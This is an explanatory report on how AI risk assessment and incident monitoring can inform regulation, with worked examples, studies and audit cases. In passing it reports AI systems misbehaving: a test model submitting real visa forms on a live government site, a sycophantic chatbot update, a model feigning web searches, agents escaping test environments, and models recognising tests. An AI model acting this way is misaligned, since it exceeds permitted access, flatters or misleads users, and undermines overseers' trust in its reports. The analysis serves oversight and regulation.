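# Risk Assessment and Harm Monitoring of AI Systems as Evidence for Regulation

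## What regulators need to know about AI harms, and where they can learn it

Risk assessment and harm monitoring are the two main ways to find out what damage artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. In risk assessment, which happens mostly before release, a company, a government institute or an outside evaluator tests a system and works out what could go wrong, how badly and how often. Harm monitoring tracks what does go wrong once people are using the system. Regulators need evidence from both to write rules, because they have to know which harms occur, to whom, how often, and which causes a rule could remove.

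Most of this evidence arrives late. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) argues that many AI risks depend on context and may appear only after release. Some of the gaps are "known unknowns", such as how a model will behave in a foreseeable high-stakes setting. Others are "unknown unknowns", such as a use nobody had imagined, which are hard to test for. Meanwhile, regulators work in a "data vacuum", a phrase the paper borrows, with no standard way to track how people use AI and what results. They can hardly tell speculative harms from actual ones, and may well write a rule that blocks useful products without addressing the harm.

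According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, AI developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Gailmard and colleagues cite as an example Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who warned publicly in 2023 that advanced AI could pose biosecurity risks. His warning drew on internal studies with domain experts, but the evidence from those studies was still not public when Gailmard and colleagues wrote.

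Evidence of AI harms is useful for enforcing existing laws as well as for writing new ones. The US agencies for medicines, consumer protection and road safety already have recall and enforcement powers that apply to AI products, but they often lack information about where to use them.

### The basic terms

This section uses a hypothetical case to explain its terms. A software company sells a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms, and a chain of clinics puts the chatbot on its website.

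| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market | The software company |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service | The chain of clinics |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so | After an update, the chatbot no longer recognises the brand name of a common blood thinner |
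| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The chatbot advises a patient on that drug to take aspirin, and a pharmacist steps in |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system contributed to harm | Another patient takes the aspirin and has a serious bleed |
| Severity | How bad the harm is | A week in hospital, as against a bruise |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is, over a stated period or number of uses | Before release, the company expects one such bleed per 100,000 consultations |
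| Exposure | The number of opportunities for harm | 400,000 consultations in the first year |
| Harm rate | Harm divided by exposure | Eight bleeds in 400,000 consultations, or 2 per 100,000 |

This report follows the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) in distinguishing hazards, which could cause harm, from incidents, which have caused it. Laws and databases often draw the line elsewhere.

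Near misses are worth recording separately, because they can expose a weakness before it causes harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. It is debatable whether the nuisance to the department already counts as harm, and people who run reporting systems often argue about such cases.

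Exposure is the most troublesome entry in the table. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which leaves open which consultations to count. If only 20,000 of the 400,000 consultations involved patients on the blood thinner, only those offered an opportunity for this harm, and the rate is 40 per 100,000 instead of 2. Both rates are correct, but the lower one describes the chatbot's risk to the average visitor and the higher one its risk to patients on the blood thinner.

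### Predicting harm and recording it

A risk assessment can forecast harms that have never happened. The worst harms have to be assessed this way, because waiting to observe them would mean letting a catastrophe happen. But assessors can only forecast harms that they think of and can test for. Monitoring records harms that have happened, including ones nobody thought of, but it does so only after the damage and misses harms that nobody notices or reports.

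Risk assessment and harm monitoring belong together because each record of harm can correct a forecast of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after release as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for emerging risks. Reviewers draw on data about where companies have integrated a model and how much people use it, data from individual applications, and records of incidents and wider effects. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list three purposes for monitoring: to check that a system runs reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and gradual drift, and to find unexpected consequences of using the system in a new or changing context.

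For a regulator the work forms a cycle, which the chatbot can illustrate:

1. Assess. The company tests the chatbot, lists the harms it can foresee and predicts one serious bleed per 100,000 consultations.
2. Release. The clinics put the chatbot online, with safeguards that fit the prediction.
3. Monitor. The company logs conversations, and the clinics record what happens to patients.
4. Analyse. The forecast implied four bleeds in the year and the clinics recorded eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in twenty, so the excess is suspicious but short of proof. Then an analyst notices that all eight came after the same update.
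5. Make a rule. The regulator requires every such chatbot to check a patient's medicines before it recommends a drug. It might also decide that a fix by this one company is enough.
6. Monitor again. The regulator compares the new rate with the old one, using the same definition of harm and the same measure of exposure. It also looks for side effects, such as patients who tire of the questions and turn to a general chatbot that asks none.

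European law already requires part of this loop. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect monitoring data throughout each system's lifetime, and Article 9 requires them to evaluate the risks those data reveal.

In practice the loop often breaks between provider and deployer. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) has developers track drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt the system monitor clinical or user safety. This division is sensible, but it means that the software company has the conversation while the clinic sees the patient, and the bleed becomes visible as an AI incident only when someone connects the two. Barriers to data sharing, some of which protect patients' privacy, make that harder. There is also little agreement on what to look for. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues'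 report complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

### Why tests before release miss harms

Better tests catch more harms in advance, but several features of AI systems keep them from catching everything.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some participants used one of three chatbot models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group.

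The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures, and trials in which a second model played the patient did not usefully predict them either. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The lesson about method holds up better: a test without human users cannot detect failures in how users and models communicate.

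Another problem is that AI outputs vary. In the same study, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got the advice to lie down in a dark room. Even identical messages can get different answers, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A good answer in a test is therefore only one of the answers a chatbot might give.

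A combination of changes can also make an AI system harmful. In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together, on the company's early assessment, they weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests, and a small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Two days of monitoring after the rollout made the problem clear, and the company withdrew the update and began adding sycophancy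 tests to its release process. This is the fastest form of the cycle, with one company acting as assessor, monitor and rule-maker. It worked because the fault was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have lasted months.

The settings in which AI systems are used also change after testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the data a system receives, users adapting their behaviour to its outputs, and uses that appear only after release. OpenAI saw an example of the last when people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

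A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have made the most serious attempt so far to narrow the gap. They take real conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They count the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then run the same count on real traffic after release to check the forecast. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted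 the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, in the cases where the two could be compared. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

That is a real advance, and regulators should want more companies to publish such forecasts, but the method is not yet close to replacing monitoring. For the model GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, largely because many rates barely moved. It also badly underestimated one behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. Only because OpenAI kept measuring after release does it know that the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

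Rare failures are even harder to find in testing. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is just under 10%, and testers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A service that handles a billion conversations would produce it about a hundred times.

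### What a raw count of incidents mixes together

So regulators need records from real use. The simplest record is a count of incidents, but a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that a system has become more dangerous. Suppose a regulator counts 100 incidents with an AI system in one year and 150 in the next, each harming one person. If use grew from 1 million to 3 million over the same period, the rate fell from 100 incidents per million uses to 50. The risk per use halved, even though 50 more people were harmed in the second year.

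That calculation assumes that every incident reaches the regulator, which never happens. A fuller account has three factors:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of incidents reported*

The count therefore depends on how much people use the system, how harmful each use is, and how readily people report the harm. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about every source of incident counts. The table below uses invented reporting shares to show how much reporting can matter. In each row, the regulator sees the same 100 and 150 incidents and the same growth in use.

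| Share of incidents reported, year 1 → year 2 | True incidents | True harm rate per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% → 100% | 100 → 150 | 100 → 50 |
| 25% → 75% | 400 → 200 | 400 → 67 |
| 50% → 25% | 200 → 600 | 200 → 200 |
| 50% → 20% | 200 → 750 | 200 → 250 |

Total harm may have halved or nearly quadrupled. The regulator can be confident that the system became safer per use only if it has reason to think the share of harms reported did not fall by half or more.

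Swings of that size are plausible because reporting often depends on who happens to look for incidents and chooses to disclose them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) discusses several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments and into other companies' computers. The public learned of these cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the breached companies. If fewer of these sources had come forward, the incident count would have been lower even though the agents were no safer.

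Mengesha and colleagues work through the real example of Americans who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated from usage figures and OpenAI's data that conversations on the subject had grown from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

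The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. Even so, an agency that saw only the database would conclude that chatbots were rapidly getting worse at responding to people in distress, when they were probably getting better. If it saw only the falling share, it could miss some 1.6 million additional conversations in which a person in distress got a bad answer.

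## Assessing the risk before release, step by step

Before release there are no incidents to count, so an assessor has to forecast harm by estimating how many people the system will affect, how often it will be wrong, and what will happen to those people when it is. Four sets of documents, each written for different organisations, describe the usual seven-step procedure.

Any organization can choose to use the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish guidance on managing AI risk (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) and on assessing a system's impact on people and society (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) requires both kinds of assessment, and an auditor can certify that an organization meets the standard. In the EU's AI Act, Article 9 binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article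 27 binds public bodies and some private companies that deploy them. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers only the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC standards | AI Act, Articles 9 and 27 | General-Purpose AI Code |
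|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Purpose, setting, users, applicable law | Scope, context and criteria for judging risk | Art. 9: intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Art. 27: process, period and frequency of use, groups affected | Risks from the model over its whole lifecycle |
| Identify hazards | Past uses, public incident reports, outside feedback | Sources of risk, events, consequences | Known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation) and any others the company finds |
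| Trace the path to harm | Impacts on people, organisations and society | Causes and consequences of each event | Art. 27: specific harms to each affected group | Scenarios for each risk |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Both, for each impact | Both, in words or numbers | Art. 9: estimates, and tests against thresholds fixed in advance | Both, in words or numbers, with model evaluations |
| Compare with a tolerance | The organisation's own | The organisation's own | Art. 9: remaining risk must be acceptable | The company's own risk tiers, with a safety margin |
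| Choose safeguards | Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk | Choose a treatment and check what risk remains | Art. 9: redesign first, then controls, then information and training. Art. 27: human oversight and complaints | Measures that keep the risk acceptable |
| Record what remains uncertain | Remaining risks, and risks that nobody can measure | Records and regular review | Art. 9: documentation kept up to date. Art. 27: results sent to the authority | A report that includes the conditions under which the case for release would fail |

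The texts largely agree on the order of the steps but specify little about method. An assessor could satisfy most of them either by calculating the risk from good data or by simply rating it "medium". Article 9 comes closest to a strict rule because it requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, though the provider chooses them.

The AI Act and ISO/IEC 23894 also define risk differently. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as shown in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). ISO/IEC 23894 uses ISO's general definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which here means the organisation's objectives. A benefits agency whose main objective is to save money could follow that standard and treat a wrongly stopped payment as minor. ISO/IEC 42005 covers effects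 on individuals and groups, so such an agency needs both standards.

### A worked case: software that flags benefit fraud

Suppose a benefits agency with 1,000,000 claimants wants to buy software that flags likely fraud. A caseworker would review each flag and could stop the claimant's payments during the investigation. The figures in this example are invented.

The assessment has to cover the caseworker, the letter to the claimant and the appeal as well as the software, because the harm comes when a caseworker acts on a flag. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, but "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes departures from that purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. If overworked caseworkers are likely to stop payments on the flag alone, the provider has to assess that risk under Article 9, even if the manual describes a flag as only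 a prompt to investigate. The agency has to describe the same process from its own side under Article 27.

To list the hazards, the assessors should ask people who know how claims go wrong, such as caseworkers, welfare advisers and claimants. They might learn that the software could mistake the uneven pay of shift workers for hidden income, or that many addresses on file are out of date, so letters asking for documents do not arrive. The Code names four risks, which at least prevents a company from leaving those off its list. None of the texts has such a list for benefit software or gives a way to tell when a list is long enough. An easy check is to have two groups draw up lists separately. If the lists barely overlap, both are probably missing many hazards.

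For the shift workers, the path from hazard to harm looks like this:

1. The software flags a claimant whose pay varies from month to month.
2. The flag is wrong, because the claimant declared everything.
3. The caseworker asks for payslips, and the claimant misses the deadline.
4. The agency stops the payments.
5. The claimant falls behind on the rent.

Each link is an assumption that could turn out false, and each is a place where a safeguard could break the path. The assessors can then put numbers on the links for all claimants together:

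*wrongful suspensions = claimants × share flagged × share of flags that are wrong × share of wrongly flagged people who lose payments*

The software flags 2% of the 1,000,000 claimants, or 20,000 people a year. Of these flags, 40% are wrong, so 8,000 people are wrongly suspected. One in ten of them loses payments, resulting in 800 wrongful suspensions a year. The 8,000 wrong flags amount to 0.8% of all claimants but 40% of all flags, so the provider could truthfully advertise the lower figure and the agency could truthfully complain about the higher one.

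The estimate of 800 wrongful suspensions a year is only as reliable as the 40% error share and the 10% suspension share behind it. Suppose that the provider measured the error share on another agency's old cases, and that the suspension share is a manager's guess. The assessors decide that the error share could be anywhere from 10% to 60% and the suspension share anywhere from 5% to 30%. The estimate then ranges from 100 wrongful suspensions a year, if both shares are at their lowest, to 3,600, if both are at their highest. Either extreme would be unlikely if the two shares were unrelated, but they may well be related, since an agency too stretched to check its data is probably also too stretched to check its flags.

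Severity needs a separate estimate because a three-day suspension is a nuisance, while a three-month suspension can leave a family homeless. If one wrongful suspension in 20 lasts longer than a month, the central forecast is 40 such cases, with a full range of 5 to 180. The 7,200 people who are wrongly flagged but keep their payments are also harmed, since they at least receive a worrying letter.

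Many organisations would replace all this with a risk matrix, in which someone rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A matrix is quick and the texts allow it, but "likelihood 3, severity 4" could describe 100 suspensions or 3,600, and nobody could check later whether it was right.

The texts help least with comparing the forecast to a tolerance. NIST's framework expressly does not prescribe a tolerance, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable without specifying to whom. For a public agency, setting the tolerance is a political decision, and it should come before the estimate, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be just above the forecast. If elected officials have set a limit of 500 wrongful suspensions a year, the forecast of 800 exceeds it. They should also ask how many the agency already causes. If caseworkers without the software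 wrongly suspend 1,500 people a year, buying it would still be an improvement.

Article 9 gives priority to design changes, so the provider could raise the score needed for a flag, though the system would then miss some fraud. The agency could also keep paying until a second official has confirmed the case. If that cuts the suspension share from 10% to 4%, the forecast falls to 320, and even with 60% of flags wrong it stays within the limit, at 480. If the second officials confirm most cases with little scrutiny and the share falls only to 7%, the forecast is 560. The decision to go ahead therefore depends on whether the second officials will properly review the cases, which nobody knows before release.

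The record should openly identify each uncertain factor and give the figure used, where it came from, and what observation would prove it wrong.

| Uncertain factor | Forecast | Question for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claimants flagged | 2% | Does it jump after an update or a change in the data? |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% (10–60%) | How many flags in a random sample turn out wrong when independent reviewers re-examine them? |
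| Share of wrongly flagged people who lose payments | 10% (5–30%), or 4% with a second check | How many of the wrongly flagged people in that sample lost payments? |
| Strength of the second check | Stops 6 in 10 wrongful suspensions | How often do second officials overrule the first? |
| Length of a wrongful suspension | 1 in 20 lasts over a month | How soon does the agency restore payments, and who waits longest? |

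It helps to work out in advance how much monitoring is needed to show whether the agency has kept to the limit of 500 wrongful suspensions. Suppose that after a year with the second check, reviewers re-examine 400 randomly chosen flags and find 6 wrongful suspensions. That rate implies 300 across all 20,000 flags, but with so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 650. If they re-examine 1,600 flags and find 24, the estimate is still 300, but the range narrows to about 200 to 440, and the agency can say with some confidence that it has kept to the limit.

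### Testing one link by experiment

Assessors can test some of the links by experiment before monitoring begins. The most ambitious public example concerns biological weapons. The fear is that a novice will ask a chatbot for help, learn the laboratory skills, obtain the materials, make a dangerous virus and release it. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests don't measure whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help.

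Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that link in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet without AI. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

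Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models were no help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

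Other measures tended to favour the group with AI. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group succeeded, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest effect is therefore quite possible for these people and these models, but a very large one is unlikely.

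The result does not extend to current models. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, GPT-5 became available partway through, and several generations have followed. The transcripts show that the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, a weakness that newer models may not have. The trial also left out specialised biology tools and trained biologists, and nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters, so the trial did not test how well those filters work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. A regulator looking at a model released in late 2026 can reuse the design but would have to run the trial again.

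The benefits agency could use this method too. It could give caseworkers 1,000 old files of claimants it knows to be innocent, flag a random half, and count how many more suspensions the flagged half receives. Within a few weeks, it would have measured how far caseworkers defer to the software.

### When a company assesses itself

Assessments often fail because of a hazard that nobody listed, which can be a mundane one. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The company disclosed the gap itself in its August assessment of the dangers of its own models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*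 (2026), the discovery retroactively worsened the rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Someone with no expertise in biology could have listed this hazard by asking whether the filters were on for everybody.

A rating can also rest on very little data. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of a catastrophe from a model that automates research and development as "very low". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the rating and found that it relied on an internal survey about how people used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the report had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the rating, but because of evidence from elsewhere. That should not reassure a regulator much, since a method that reaches the right answer without good evidence could give the same answer when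 that answer is wrong.

By August the question had become harder, because AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the company's safety policy, which Anthropic crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

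METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A reader would have taken the public wording, though not false, to mean that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. Anthropic chose that wording itself, and it is the company the threshold binds. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

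Part of the trouble was that the speed-up couldn't be measured precisely enough to tell whether a company was above or below the threshold of 2. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the recent speed-up at about 1.9 times, but that estimates based on other reasonable assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anyone who sets such a threshold should decide in advance what happens when the plausible range extends to both sides of it. The cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows otherwise.

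Outside review helps, but how much depends on what reviewers can see and who controls what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. For the study of research speed, METR had far more access and kept control of its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public therefore has to take much of METR's judgement on trust, although it knows that METR saw the evidence.

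The Code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, and NIST's framework recommends involving people who did not build the system. But Articles 9 and 27 let providers and deployers do their own assessments. Our benefits agency would therefore be assessing its own purchase, and it has a reason to approve the system because it wants the savings.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

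A legal duty to bring in an outside assessor works only if someone enforces it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

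For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies can use the same software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

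It can also be cheaper not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more. This may be why nearly all the ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8.

The audits that employers do publish are often poor evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. At least one used scores from a random number generator instead of the scores the tool had given applicants. An employer may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit might contain none of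 its own hiring decisions.

Missing data was the biggest problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was in question. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share was 28%. An auditor could publish a range of this kind with almost no extra work, just as the benefits agency can publish the range 100 to 3,600 beside its figure of 800.

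The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had most trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. Complaints can't make up for the missing disclosures, because applicants rarely know that software has screened them.

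Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, though it covers the department's enforcement in general. Separately, City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller has also faulted New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, so a real benefits agency there could leave its fraud software off the list.

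## Deciding what counts as an incident and how to classify it

Once the benefits agency starts using its fraud software, someone has to decide what to record as an incident. If caseworkers wrongly stop 300 people's payments in a year, that could be 300 incidents or one. It could also be none, if the only evidence is a statistical estimate and nobody can identify a claimant who lost money. The count depends on how an incident is defined, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was still no consensus on a definition in July 2025.

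### Three definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, such as a near miss, is classified as a hazard.

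The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors do not judge whether an allegation is true, according to their current rules, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

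The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is an independent collection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public", "causes or potentially causes harm", and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The repository is otherwise broader than the other two, since it also collects controversies and includes algorithms and automation that few people would call AI.

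| | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require actual harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it admit allegations? | The definition does not mention them, but the OECD's own monitor relies on news reports | Yes, expressly | The definition does not mention them, but the repository draws on media and legal reports |
| Does it admit near misses? | Only as hazards | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Yes, as events that potentially cause harm |

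The choice of definition can change an incident count severalfold. Suppose a regulator hears of 40 events involving medical chatbots in a year. Ten involve proven harm, 18 involve harm alleged by a patient, and in 12 someone intervened before anybody was hurt. A strict reading of the OECD's definition gives 10 incidents, 12 hazards and 18 unresolved cases. The AI Incident Database could list all 40 as incidents, and AIAAIC could list those that became public.

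A regulator that waits for proof will count fewer false claims, but its data will arrive late because a lawsuit or an official inquiry can take years. Accepting allegations reveals problems sooner, but also lets in some claims that later prove unfounded and others that are settled without anyone establishing what happened. If the total includes near misses, it can't be read as a count of people harmed, and the near misses can be hard to separate out afterwards. In an early set of labels on 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

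The practical solution is to accept all of these events and label each one on arrival as confirmed harm, alleged harm or a near miss. The regulator can then make a strict or a broad count from the same records, and change a label when new evidence comes in.

### A dozen wrongful arrests

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes an Atlanta man who spent ten days in jail because a false face-recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. Suppose one faulty system leads to a dozen arrests like his.

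The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so the twelve arrests could count as one incident, but it also allows counting them as twelve. The AI Incident Database has a category called a variant for a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has a similar cause and harm. Its editors could record one incident with eleven variants. But Atherton and McGregor generally prefer separate incidents when sources document different victims and dates, which would make twelve. They also allow a record for a broader episode alongside records for the events within it, so thirteen is possible. Later news stories and lawsuits about the same arrest add reports to its record without adding incidents.

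When one fault in a product leads to the arrest of twelve people, a regulator should record both the number of faults and the number of people harmed, and use the number of people to calculate a harm rate. The number of faults matters because it affects the remedy. A vendor with a single fault behind twelve arrests may need only to repair the product, while a vendor with twelve different faults, each behind one arrest, should probably withdraw it.

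How repeated failures are counted matters more for AI than for most products because one model can make the same mistake for millions of people. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced variants as a way to group such failures, partly because they expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically. Grouping keeps a database manageable, but counting the groups then understates the harm from the most widely used systems.

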